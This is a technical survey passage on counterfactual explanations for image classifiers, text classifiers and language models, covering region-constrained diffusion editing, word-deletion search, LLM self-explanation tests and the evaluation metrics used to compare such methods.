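$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As t increases, ᾱ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 and the picture disappears into the noise. By removing noise a little at a time, the trained model can turn pure noise into a new image. To make a counterfactual, a program starts partway, from a noisy version of the factual input, and lets the classifier steer:

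1. Add enough noise to hide the details but keep the overall composition.
2. Estimate what the clean image would look like.
3. Give this estimate to the classifier, and calculate how the pixels would have to change to make the target class more probable.
4. Remove a little noise, and shift the image in that direction. Penalties for departing from the original hold the shift back.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

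*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a schedule of 200 steps and starts from step 60. The estimate in step 2 matters because the classifier was trained on clean images, so its gradients on noisy ones are unreliable. DiME, the first method of this kind, reran the remaining denoising steps for every estimate. Later methods save time by making the estimate in a single calculation, which is less accurate.

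The diffusion model makes the result look like a photograph, because it tends to remove faint adversarial patterns along with the noise. But the noise covers the whole picture, so the model also redraws the background. The classifier's gradient also affects every pixel.

*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) includes a photograph that a classifier correctly labels as a jay. An earlier method turns it into a realistic picture that the classifier labels as a bulbul, another bird. The method changes the bird's head and feathers, but also the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, so a viewer can't tell which changes flipped the decision. When Sobieski and colleagues allowed changes only to the head, or only to the body, either was enough to flip it. The changes to the branch and caption were therefore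 avoidable, but they may still have contributed to the flip in the earlier method's picture. Testing this would require restoring the original branch and caption in that picture.

### Confining the edit to a region

Sobieski and colleagues fix the region before the search begins. If x* is the factual input, y the target class and R a mask with a 1 for every pixel that may change, they sample from

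$$p\bigl(x \mid \arg\max_{y'} f(y'\mid x)=y,\ (1-R)\odot x=(1-R)\odot x^*\bigr)$$

A program called RCSB searches for a realistic image that the classifier assigns to the target class and that matches the original everywhere outside the region being edited. This is a form of inpainting, or filling a hole in an image so that the filling fits its surroundings.

To choose the region, RCSB uses Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that scores each pixel by its contribution to the current label. The highest-scoring pixels are usually scattered, so RCSB divides the image into square cells and adds up the absolute values of the scores in each cell. It keeps the highest-scoring cells until they cover a chosen share of the image. A cell with a hundred pixels that score 0.1 each ranks above a cell with one pixel that scores 5. In a photograph of a squirrel, the top 5% of pixels are scattered,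 while the top 5% of cells cover its head.

For the filling, RCSB uses a relative of the diffusion model that learned from images with holes in them. It puts noise only inside the region, so the classifier always has the real surroundings to work with. Each of its 100 steps calculates

$$x_{n-1} = \mu\,\hat{x} + (1-\mu)\Bigl(x_n + s\,\frac{\bar g}{\lVert \bar g_{\text{first}}\rVert}\Bigr)$$

where xₙ is the current image, x̂ is the network's estimate of the finished image, ḡ is the classifier's smoothed gradient and s sets its strength. The weight μ is greatest at the end. The classifier therefore has most influence early on and little in the last steps, when it might add adversarial details.

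Sobieski and colleagues arrived at this formula by correcting one failure after another. Their test picture was a zebra that had to become a sorrel, a chestnut horse, with the region covering the whole animal. Using the classifier's gradient on the noisy image itself produced an unrealistic filling. They then made four corrections:

- They calculated the gradient on the estimate x̂ instead, and a shape like a horse appeared.
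- They smoothed the gradient over successive steps with the Adam rule, which filled in missing parts of the animal.
- They divided every gradient by the length of the first one, which reduced artefacts and improved the colours.
- They started from a partly noised version of the original region instead of pure noise. The original animal then guides the filling, and the changes are subtler.

### Zebras, sorrels and five scores

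The standard test uses three pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: zebra and sorrel, cheetah and cougar, and Persian and Egyptian cat. For each pair, Sobieski and colleagues took about 2,000 photographs that the classifier labelled correctly and tried to edit each one so that the classifier would assign it to the other class. Researchers compare methods on five scores.

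The flip rate is the share of images that receive the target label. It measures validity.

FID measures realism. A network converts every image into a list of numbers, and FID compares the averages μ and covariances Σ of these lists for real images (r) and generated ones (g):

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

A lower FID means that the counterfactuals look more like real images. A counterfactual that keeps most of its original's pixels will look real for that reason alone, so a variant called sFID compares the counterfactuals with originals other than the ones they were made from.

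S³ measures how similar each counterfactual is to its own original, according to another network, with 1 as the maximum.

COUT is supposed to measure sparsity. Starting from the factual input, one inserts the counterfactual's pixels in M batches, those that changed most first. If Δₘ is the target's probability minus the original class's probability after m batches,

$$\text{COUT}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\frac{\Delta_m+\Delta_{m+1}}{2}$$

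(Sobieski and colleagues print a minus sign where there should be a plus, which would cancel every image except the first and last.) The table gives results for zebras and sorrels. ACE filters an adversarial attack through a diffusion model, LDCE works on a compressed representation of the image, and DVCE also uses the gradients of a second classifier that has been made robust to such attacks.

| Method | FID | sFID | S³ | COUT | Flip rate |
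|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 67.7 | 98.4 | 0.90 | −0.25 | 81.0% |
| LDCE | 84.2 | 107.2 | 0.78 | −0.06 | 88.0% |
| DVCE | 33.1 | 43.9 | 0.62 | −0.21 | 57.8% |
| RCSB, 10% of the image | 8.0 | 16.2 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 94.7% |
| RCSB, 30% of the image | 13.0 | 20.4 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 99.7% |

On the other two pairs, RCSB with a 10% region flipped every decision. Its FID was 17.2 and 23.0, compared with 46.9 and 46.6 for DVCE, the best of the other methods. Some of this advantage comes from leaving 90% of each photograph unchanged, and FID rises as the region grows. But even with a 30% region, RCSB had a lower FID than any earlier method.

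The COUT figures are harder to interpret. A score near 1 means that the first few batches of pixels flip the decision, so the remaining changes weren't needed. But if there were ten batches, all of them needed, and the classifier was always certain, the decision would flip only with the last batch and COUT would be −0.9. An irreducible counterfactual can score very badly because COUT is higher when changes take effect early, and superfluous changes after that don't lower it.

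### Masks that move with the edit

A region fixed in advance may not suit an edit such as a smile, which alters the face as it develops. MaskDiME, built by Guo and colleagues, chooses the region again at every step by taking the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest. The region covers 5% of the image for smiles and 10% for most other tasks. Within it, MaskDiME marks a smaller region. The classifier receives an estimate that uses the generated picture inside this smaller region and the original image everywhere else.

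Guo and colleagues tested the masks by adding and removing smiles in photographs of celebrities, and used a separate network to count how many facial attributes changed. The average was 5.7 without a mask, 3.0 with a fixed mask and 2.8 with the moving masks. FID fell more sharply, from 15.9 to 4.2 and then 0.7. The moving masks made the pictures much more realistic than a fixed mask did, but changed almost as many attributes.

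On the same task, *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduced the count to 1.7. Its program keeps the noise at one level, makes up to 15 small corrections, and stops as soon as the target's probability reaches 0.85. On a sharper set of photographs, letting the program continue past that point raised the number of changed attributes from 1.22 to 1.42. The flip rate stayed at 99.9%, but COUT improved from 0.62 to 0.66. With two classes, the decision flips at a probability of 0.5, so even stopping at 0.85 can still allow unneeded changes.

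Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, edit a compressed code of the image, which made their program 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME. Decoding normally alters the whole picture slightly. The program therefore copies the original pixels back everywhere outside the final mask:

$$x' = M\odot x_{\text{decoded}} + (1-M)\odot x$$

The program also corrects a conflict between the classifier and the generative model, which often push the image in opposite directions. It weakens only the part of the classifier's push that directly opposes the generative model. In tests with smiles, this changed an average of 1.30 attributes and flipped 99.6% of decisions. Keeping the whole push raised the average to 2.16 attributes, while completely removing the opposing part lowered the flip rate to 95.6%.

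The next table compares these methods on ImageNet. Each cell gives FID and then S³.

| Method and approximate region | Zebra, sorrel | Cheetah, cougar | Persian, Egyptian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCSB, 10% | 8.0, 0.88 | 17.2, 0.92 | 23.0, 0.87 |
| RCSB, 30% | 13.0, 0.82 | 30.2, 0.87 | 41.1, 0.79 |
| MaskDiME, 10% | 32.5, 0.94 | 37.4, 0.93 | 36.2, 0.87 |
| CLEAR, 30% | 24.3, 0.96 | 21.6, 0.96 | 26.7, 0.98 |

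RCSB with a small region has the lowest FID on all three pairs. When RCSB and CLEAR can each edit about 30% of the image, CLEAR has the lower FID on two pairs, and its images stay closer to the originals on all three. CLEAR also flipped at least 99.9% of the decisions, so it looks like the best of these methods for large edits such as turning one animal into another.

For faces, the ranking of methods depends on the task. On smiles, FiRe and RCSB tied at 1.22 changed attributes on the sharper photographs. For making people look older or younger, ECED, a 2025 method that adjusts its decoder to each photograph, changed 0.84 attributes, compared with 1.38 for CLEAR and 1.46 for FiRe. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) lets users switch named concepts on and off and confines the edit with a gradient mask.

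Counting changed attributes shows how far an edit spreads, but not which changes were needed to alter the classifier's decision. If a classifier uses make-up to recognise smiles, a change in make-up counts against the method even though it may be part of the reason for the classifier's decision. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that when the original pixels are copied back outside the mask, finding no change there confirms that the copying worked but doesn't show that the mask was in the right place.

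### What a flip inside a region proves

Sobieski and colleagues claim that confining the edit lets us reason causally about the model. If only the bird's head has changed, they write, one can "state with certainty" that the new prediction is based on the head. They are right that the change to the head caused the flip, and that nothing else had to change. But the rest of the picture may still have mattered to either decision. For example, the model might label a bird with the new beak "bulbul" only if its body is roughly the right shape.

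The RCSB experiments show that flipping the classifier's decision by editing one region reveals little about the other regions. They compared how often edits flipped the decision for random blotches and for regions chosen by attribution.

| Region | Zebra, sorrel | Cheetah, cougar | Persian, Egyptian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10–20% of the image | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| By attribution, 20% | 97.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
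| Random, 20–30% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| By attribution, 30% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |

Attribution helps most with zebras and sorrels. Even there, editing a random region succeeds about nine times out of ten, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the original decision depended on that particular region.

In another example, a user marked different parts of a cat by hand. Giving only the paws a tiger's colouring changed the classification to "tiger", and so did changing only the snout. Since either edit is enough, neither part has to change, and the snout edit alone doesn't show that the paws were irrelevant. To test whether changing the classification requires a change to a particular part, one can freeze that part and let the program edit everything else.

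The automatic regions also depend on a second explanation method. Sobieski and colleagues tried 11 attribution methods on images of zebras and sorrels. The flip rate ranged from 86.0% to 98.4%, and FID ranged from 7.5 to 15.2. They chose Integrated Gradients because its scores were the most balanced, but none of those scores measures whether the classifier relied on the region for the original decision. If two attribution methods select different parts of the animal, RCSB may produce two different valid explanations.

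The constraint also doesn't remove unneeded changes inside the region. RCSB can alter an animal's colour, texture and shape together without checking whether changing the colour alone would have been enough. Pruning can undo changes one at a time in a table, but this is harder in an image because colour and shape share the same pixels.

### When the caption is a real reason

Limiting edits to a region around the bird excludes the caption before anyone has checked whether the classifier uses it. If one photographer took many of the bulbul pictures in the training data, the classifier could be relying on the caption to choose the label, and a counterfactual that changed the caption would reveal a flaw in the model.

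Bender and colleagues added a mark like a copyright tag to the corner of celebrity photographs, so that the tag correlated with smiling, and trained classifiers on the resulting images. They compared DiME, its faster successor FastDiME, ACE and their own method, SCE. SCE follows the gradients of a smoother copy of the classifier, which makes its search less sensitive to small irregularities in the original classifier. It also restores parts of the original image at every step and prevents a second counterfactual for the same photograph from reusing the changes in the first.

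Bender and colleagues checked whether the flips depended on quirks of one network. They trained a second network, from different starting weights, to imitate the classifier, then gave it the successful counterfactuals. Only 12% of DiME's flips and 15% of FastDiME's carried over to the second network, compared with 56% of ACE's and all of SCE's. The flips that did not carry over probably relied on irregularities in the classifier, much as adversarial examples do, even though a diffusion model had kept the images realistic.

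They also simulated a user who knew about the tag and used the counterfactuals to correct the training data. On photographs where the tag was no longer correlated with smiling, retraining on the corrected data removed 70% of the classifier's errors with SCE, 38% with ACE and 3% with DiME. With a vision transformer as the classifier instead, SCE removed 31% and ACE 16%. ACE did better on ordinary photographs without the tag, where it flipped 99% of decisions about smiling compared with 81% for SCE, and slightly more of its flips carried over.

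Bender and colleagues also explained a classifier that recognises blond hair. One of SCE's counterfactuals darkened the hair, and another added a beard. Limiting edits to a mask around the hair would have excluded the beard, and so removed the evidence that the classifier was using signs of a person's sex to judge hair colour.

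## Text classifiers and language models that explain themselves

Text is easier to test than a photograph, because anyone can take a word out of a document and query the classifier again. *Explaining Documents' Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2011) introduced the word-deletion method that Wachter and colleagues saw as the closest forerunner of their own. Its main application was at a firm that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages and has to tell its customers why it blocked a particular page.

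In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost in effect define an explanation as an irreducible counterfactual that only deletes words.

### Deleting words

Suppose a page contains only the words "casino poker bonus tonight". An invented classifier gives them weights of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, and blocks any page that scores 0.5 or more. This page scores 1.3. Martens and Provost's search proceeds as follows:

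1. Delete each word on its own. The scores are 0.7 without "casino", 0.9 without "poker", 1.0 without "bonus" and 1.3 without "tonight", so the page stays blocked each time.
2. Take the deletion that lowered the score most, "casino", and combine it with each of the other words. Deleting "casino" and "poker" leaves 0.3, and deleting "casino" and "bonus" leaves 0.4. Both pairs unblock the page, so both are explanations. Deleting "casino" and "tonight" leaves 0.7.
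3. Continue from the most promising deletion that hasn't yet unblocked the page, but skip any set that contains an explanation already found.
4. Stop after a fixed number of rounds, such as 30.

Step 3 keeps "tonight" out of the results. Deleting "casino", "poker" and "tonight" would also unblock the page, but the search skips that combination because deleting "casino" and "poker" is enough.

With a linear classifier, the first explanation the search finds is always one of the shortest. The search deletes words in order, starting with the one that adds most to the score. If deleting the top two doesn't unblock the page, deleting any other pair won't either, because no other pair adds more to the score.

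A nonlinear classifier offers no such guarantee. The search might delete "casino" first and then have to delete "poker" and "bonus" as well, although deleting only those two would have changed the classification. Martens and Provost therefore add a final step that checks whether a smaller set of words within each explanation would be enough, but in their experiments it never found one.

They tested the method on 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content. One explanation consisted of six words, including "welcome" and "enter". Many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age. The classifier had learned this pattern, so the words belonged in the explanation even though they look irrelevant.

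Deleting words from a page can explain why a classifier blocked it, but is much less useful for explaining why the classifier allowed a page. Often the only explanation is that the page contained none of the many combinations of words that would have led the classifier to block it.

*A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020) compares this search with two alternatives on three text datasets and ten behavioural datasets. A typical behavioural task is to predict someone's gender from the films they have watched, where deleting a feature means removing a film from the list. The alternatives rank features by importance, one using LIME and the other SHAP, then delete features from the top of the ranking until the decision changes. LIME and SHAP both produce their rankings by deleting random sets of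 features and fitting a simple linear model to the resulting scores.

For linear models, all three methods found an explanation of at most 30 features in 97% to 99% of cases. For nonlinear models, the original search succeeded in 88.7% of cases, compared with 92.7% for the LIME version and 90.6% for the SHAP version. For some nonlinear models, deleting any single feature leaves the score unchanged, so the original search has to pick its first deletions at random and may run out of rounds. The original search was usually the fastest, with a median time below one second on every dataset.

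The ranked methods have no pruning step, so an unneeded feature stays in the explanation if it ranks above a needed one. Ramon and colleagues also ran a random search, keeping any deletion that lowered the score. On the dataset with the longest records, its median explanation for a linear model had 30 features, compared with 3 for the other three methods.

### Rewriting with a language model

Deleting words leaves broken sentences and can't show what could have been written instead. A language model can replace words and keep the text fluent, but it writes the whole text again, so any word can change. Its training also rewards likely text more than fidelity to an original. Asked to make "Anna found the plot dull" positive, a model might write "What a gripping plot, James thought!" This changes the name, the word order and the tone, although replacing "dull" might have been enough.

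One remedy is to measure the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, convert it into a closeness score:

$$\text{closeness}(x,x') = 1-\frac{\text{edit distance}(x,x')}{\max(|x|,|x'|)}$$

A sample review calls a film "dull, predictable" and says it "failed to engage the audience". One positive rewrite calls the film "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", which takes seven word edits to an eleven-word sentence, for a closeness of 0.36. Another replaces only "dull", "predictable" and "failed", for a closeness of 0.73.

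A program can generate several rewrites and keep the closest one that flips the decision. But edit distance only counts edits and doesn't test whether each one helped flip the decision. Changing one name in a 500-word review lowers the closeness by only 0.002, so an irrelevant name change can easily remain in the rewrite that the program keeps.

Masked infilling limits the edits more strictly. The program blanks out chosen words, and a language model fills the blanks while the rest of the text stays fixed, much as RCSB fills one region of a photograph. If only "dull" is blank, the model can't change Anna to James. The program can start with the word that most affects the classifier's decision and add blanks until the decision flips. It may still blank out more words than necessary, so the unneeded changes have to be undone afterward.

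Another approach, used in *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), is to check each rewrite with the classifier. A language model writes a counterfactual, and if the classifier doesn't give it the intended label, the language model tries again with feedback, such as a list of the words that most influenced the classifier or a written criticism of the last attempt. With Llama 3.3 70B as the writer, a single attempt changed the topic that a classifier assigned to news articles 42% of the time. Repeated attempts with written criticism raised this to 90%, while the average similarity in meaning to the original fell from 0.71 to 0.53. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because turning a sports story into a business story changes its meaning. On film reviews, both the success rate and the similarity rose slightly.

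The program stops as soon as the label flips. Wang and colleagues found that without this rule, later rounds could spoil a counterfactual that already worked. As with NICE, stopping early doesn't remove unnecessary edits already made.

### Asking a model about its own decision

A language model can also act as the classifier and then write its own counterfactual. A doctor might ask what would have led it to rate a patient as low risk, and it might answer that a blood pressure of 110 would have. The doctor can check this by changing the blood pressure to 110 and entering the case in a new conversation, where the earlier answer can't influence the result.

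Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such answers are valid and whether they are minimal. They used three small prediction tasks:

- whether someone earns more than $50,000, from age and education (1,920 combinations)
- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 combinations)
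- whether a patient has heart disease, from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 combinations)

The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model made a prediction for every combination of values, so the researchers could look up the nearest combination with the other prediction for any case. The predictions didn't need to be accurate, because the test compared each model only with itself.

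As in NICE, the distance was the average change across all features, with each numeric change measured as a fraction of the feature's range. One more bedroom is a quarter of the range from 1 to 5, and a house has four features, so the extra bedroom adds 0.0625 to the distance. The excess distance is how much farther a valid counterfactual is from the original case than the nearest valid counterfactual is.

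Each model had to give two counterfactuals for every case. The first could be any counterfactual. The second, requested in a separate conversation, had to make the smallest change that would flip the model's prediction, and the request explained how to calculate the distance. The table averages the results over the seven models.

| Task | Request | Valid | Excess distance | Exactly minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
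| Income | Any change | 97.1% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | Smallest change | 36.3% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | Any change | 95.6% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
| House prices | Smallest change | 19.6% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | Any change | 97.9% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest change | 27.1% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

Validity on the income task fell from 97.14% to 36.30% when the models were asked to make the smallest change. Across all tasks, the models found the exact minimum 14.9% of the time when asked for it and 2.89% of the time when the request was less restrictive.

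The high validity on the freer request is weak evidence of self-knowledge. When o3 had to make a cheap house expensive, 46% of its answers were the largest house possible, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Anyone who knows that bigger houses cost more could give that answer without knowing anything about o3. The answer could also lead a reader to treat all four features as reasons. Mayne and colleagues measured distances and didn't test which changes could be undone, but their maps of the models' decisions would make that test easy.

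Finding the smallest change that switches a decision requires locating the point where it switches, and the models' changes mostly fell short of that point. Such a counterfactual may still identify the right feature but change it too little. Requiring the exact minimum is also a strict standard, since an answer that changes age by one year more than necessary counts as a failure.

Mayne and colleagues investigated why the models gave invalid counterfactuals. On the income task, 91.4% of Llama's invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question, so unstable decisions were not the cause there. The reasoning models picked the nearest of four houses at least 98% of the time, so arithmetic doesn't explain their failures. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, the larger DeepSeek model never tried to predict its own answer, and it often described the decision boundary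 as if it belonged to another model. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

### Tests from 2026

Kalyvas and colleagues tested self-written counterfactuals on film reviews and on pairs of sentences in which one may follow from the other. They used ten models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Counterfactuals written by the smallest models changed those models' decisions between 4% and 51% of the time, depending on the family and task, while those written by the largest did so between 87% and 94% of the time.

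They also checked whether the edits fell on words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the label. For the largest models, only 50% to 59% of the edits did. The other edits may still be relevant, because a model may rely on words that people overlook, but those edits are the ones to try undoing first.

In another version of the test, the model first listed the words behind its decision and then changed only those. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on film reviews, this made the edits look more sensible to a person, raising the share of edits on marked evidence from 43% to 60%, but it lowered the share of successful flips from 92% to 82%.

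In several tests of newer models, researchers supply the edit and ask the model only whether it would change its answer. This should be easier than inventing the smallest edit, but Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found that 18 models had only limited skill at it. For example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a school maths problem and predicted that adding a short misleading statement would make no difference. When the researchers added it, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten.

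In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a program that finds the largest number in a list. Two of its five attempts used an explicit loop. When the prompt also asked for three helper variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", all five attempts used one. Opus had predicted that the names wouldn't lead it to use loops. A model can therefore dismiss an edit as irrelevant even though the edit changes its output. More capable models didn't consistently do better on this test.

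Training helps models predict how prompt edits will change their answers, though perhaps not by giving them a view of their own workings. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models on the measured effects of thousands of prompt edits, and the models became much better at predicting such effects. But when the researchers trained two small models on the same records of how one of them behaved, that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other did. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, similarly found that models' predictions about themselves were no more accurate than their predictions about "capable AI agents in general".

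The most favourable evidence concerns explanations in ordinary prose. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) showed other models one model's decision and explanation, then asked them to predict that model's decision on a real case that differed in one or two features. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors for the 18 models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. A model's own explanation helped slightly more than one written by a different model that had made the same decision, which suggests some self-knowledge.

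Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five models making predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that when the numbers were equal it would avoid intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

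## Automatic metrics and what they miss

The tests of language models compared each explanation with what the model did on other inputs. Most comparisons of counterfactual methods query the model only once per counterfactual, to see whether the decision flipped, and calculate the other scores from the altered input and the training data. These scores take little compute and are easy to compare, but they provide very little information about which changes were needed to flip the decision.

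Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) used versions of several of these formulas in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* and found that such metrics correlate only weakly with people's ratings.

| Metric | Formula | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | $\frac{1}{n}\sum \mathbf{1}[F(x')=\text{target}]$ | high |
| Sparsity | $\sum_i \mathbf{1}[x_i\neq x'_i]$ | low |
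| Proximity | $D(x,x')=\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \lvert x_i-x'_i\rvert / R_i$ | low |
| Closeness to training data | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} D(x',x_{(j)})$ | low |
| Log-likelihood | $\log p(x')$ | high |
| Local outlier factor | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\rho(x_{(j)})/\rho(x')$ | about 1 or less |
| Agreement of a second classifier | $P_1(\text{target}\mid x')\cdot P_2(\text{target}\mid x')$ | high |
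| Overlap with SHAP | $\sum_{i\in C\cap T}\lvert\phi_i\rvert \,/\, \sum_{i\in T}\lvert\phi_i\rvert$ | high |

In these formulas, n is the number of cases, m is the number of features and Rᵢ is the range of feature i in the data, so D is the average change as a fraction of the range. The training cases nearest to the counterfactual are x₍₁₎ to x₍ₖ₎. The density p comes from a model of the data, and ρ measures how tightly the training cases cluster around a point. P₁ comes from the model being explained and P₂ from a separately trained one. C is the set of changed features, φᵢ is feature i's SHAP value (an estimate of its Shapley value), and T is the set of features with the largest values. Programs often simplify the outlier factor. For example, *CONFEX* (2025) reports +1 for a counterfactual that fits the data and −1 for one that doesn't.

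Suppose a search tells the refused applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £44,000 instead of £30,000, a debt of £8,000 instead of £10,000, and seven years at her address instead of three. The bank's formula gives this application exactly 0.5, so the counterfactual is valid, and it changes three features. If the features' ranges are £100,000, £50,000 and 40 years, the changes are 0.14, 0.04 and 0.10 of a range, and the proximity is their average, 0.093. Suppose also that one of the two nearest customers has an income of £46,000, a debt of £8,000 and nine years at their address, and the other has an income of £40,000, a debt of £13,000 and seven years at theirs. With k = 2, the closeness to training data is 0.035.

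Now suppose a second bank does count years at the address:

$$f_2 = 0.02 \times \text{income} - 0.01 \times \text{debt} + 0.01 \times \text{years} - 0.37$$

This bank also refuses the applicant, with a score of 0.16, and gives the altered application exactly 0.5. All three changes are necessary here, since the score falls to 0.46 without the extra years, 0.48 without the debt cut and 0.22 without the higher income. At the first bank, the extra years are spurious. But the altered application is the same row of numbers at both banks, so its sparsity, proximity, closeness, log-likelihood and outlier factor must be identical. Metrics can also tie in this way within a single model. In the five-feature loan example, changing {1,3,4} and changing {1,2,5} both lead to approval and have the same sparsity and proximity, although the change to feature 5 does nothing.

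Some metrics even give a better score to the counterfactual with the spurious change. If the first bank's applicant keeps her three years at her address, sparsity improves to 2 and proximity to 0.06, but her closeness to the same two customers worsens from 0.035 to 0.068. With the correlation between income and years assumed earlier, the log-likelihood also falls by 0.2, because customers on £44,000 have typically spent 5.8 years at their address.

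Changing an additional feature in a counterfactual never lowers its overlap with SHAP. Suppose the average customer has an income of £40,000 and a debt of £15,000. The applicant's SHAP values at the first bank are then 0.2 for income, 0.05 for debt and 0 for years, ignoring signs. Changing only her income, to £45,000, gives an overlap of 0.8, while changing all three features gives 1. The explanation with a spurious change therefore scores higher than the one that changes only income.

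Researchers use a second classifier mainly to detect adversarial examples. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) found that several image metrics gave good scores to tiny adversarial-like changes, and that agreement with a second classifier was less vulnerable to them. But if the bank's model uses star signs and the second model doesn't, a correct counterfactual that changes only the star sign will score badly on this metric. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) includes a score that counts an image as a success if the second classifier assigns it to the target class, even if the model being explained does not.

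The choice of second classifier may matter less when the aim is only to rank methods. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) re-scored its images with six other classifiers of varying quality, and the method rankings had an average correlation of 0.949.

### Undoing changes as a test

The direct way to check whether a change was needed is to undo it and query the model again. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of 11 methods, includes a simple version of this check, a redundancy score that counts the changes you can undo, one at a time, without losing the new decision. *MCCE* (Redelmeier, Jullum and colleagues, 2021) uses the same score for 1,000 people in the Adult income data, with a neural network as the classifier. The table gives some of the averages from *MCCE*.

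| Method | Features changed | Redundancy | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LIME | 1.4 | 0.0 | 25% |
| DiCE | 1.6 | 0.5 | 100% |
| MCCE | 2.3 | 1.2 | 100% |
| Growing Spheres | 5.5 | 3.8 | 100% |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 6.0 | 4.3 | 48% |
| C-CHVAE | 8.7 | 7.1 | 100% |
| REVISE | 8.2 | 9.2 | 100% |

AR-LIME finds the smallest change using a linear approximation of the model. MCCE samples realistic cases and keeps a valid one with the fewest changes, yet half of its changes are redundant. The share is about a third for DiCE and four fifths for C-CHVAE. Methods that change more features tend to make more redundant changes. The average number of changes is therefore a rough guide to how many redundant changes a method makes, though it can't identify them in a single counterfactual.

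REVISE, which searches an autoencoder's codes, has a higher score for redundant changes than for changes overall, which is impossible if both scores count the same things. The result for Growing Spheres also looks very different from that of Ignatiev and colleagues, who found that the method's counterfactuals almost never contained unneeded changes. They tested a version that tried to undo changes at the end, a step that Pawelczyk and colleagues don't mention when describing the method.

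Redelmeier and colleagues consider redundancy the least important of their metrics because it ignores the dependence between features. That dependence matters when a counterfactual is used as advice, but an explanation of the decision only has to show which features had to change for the model's output to change.

A more serious problem is that redundancy can miscount the removable changes, for the same reason that pruning can stop too early. For the lender that wants matching addresses, redundancy is zero, although two of the three changes could be removed. In the five-feature example, changing every feature gives a redundancy of 4, but at most three changes can be removed because approval needs at least two.

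A complete test undoes every combination. For c changes, this takes

$$2^c - 2$$

queries, leaving out the two cases whose decisions are already known. A benchmark could then report the share of counterfactuals that are irreducible, together with the shares of changes that are necessary and spurious. Three changes need six queries, so testing 1,000 such counterfactuals takes 6,000, which is little work for someone running the model on their own computer. The number of queries roughly doubles with each further change.

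For long lists of changes, a program can undo each change alone and then try random combinations. If undoing any of them keeps the new decision, the counterfactual is reducible, but finding none doesn't prove that it is irreducible. The program must also treat a categorical variable as one feature. If it stores occupation as several yes-or-no columns and undoes them separately, it will test the model on people with two occupations or none.

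### How often a feature changes

Some researchers generate many counterfactuals for one person and measure a feature's importance by how often it changes. Unneeded changes distort this measure. Albini and colleagues tested how much these changes matter on the Adult income data and two credit datasets, HELOC and Lending Club, using boosted trees built with XGBoost.

For each person, they took the 100 nearest people with the other decision as counterfactuals. They ranked the features by how often they changed, reduced each counterfactual to one they considered irreducible, and ranked the features again. They compared the two rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if they order every pair of features the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations, averaged over 1,000 people, ranged from 0.03 to 0.77 for these frequency-based rankings. Rankings based on Shapley values changed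 less, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.84, because spurious changes already have a Shapley value of zero.

The choice of counterfactuals probably increased the effect. A real person who received a different decision is likely to differ in many features, so the original frequencies partly measure how much people vary. A method that changes only one or two features leaves fewer changes to remove.

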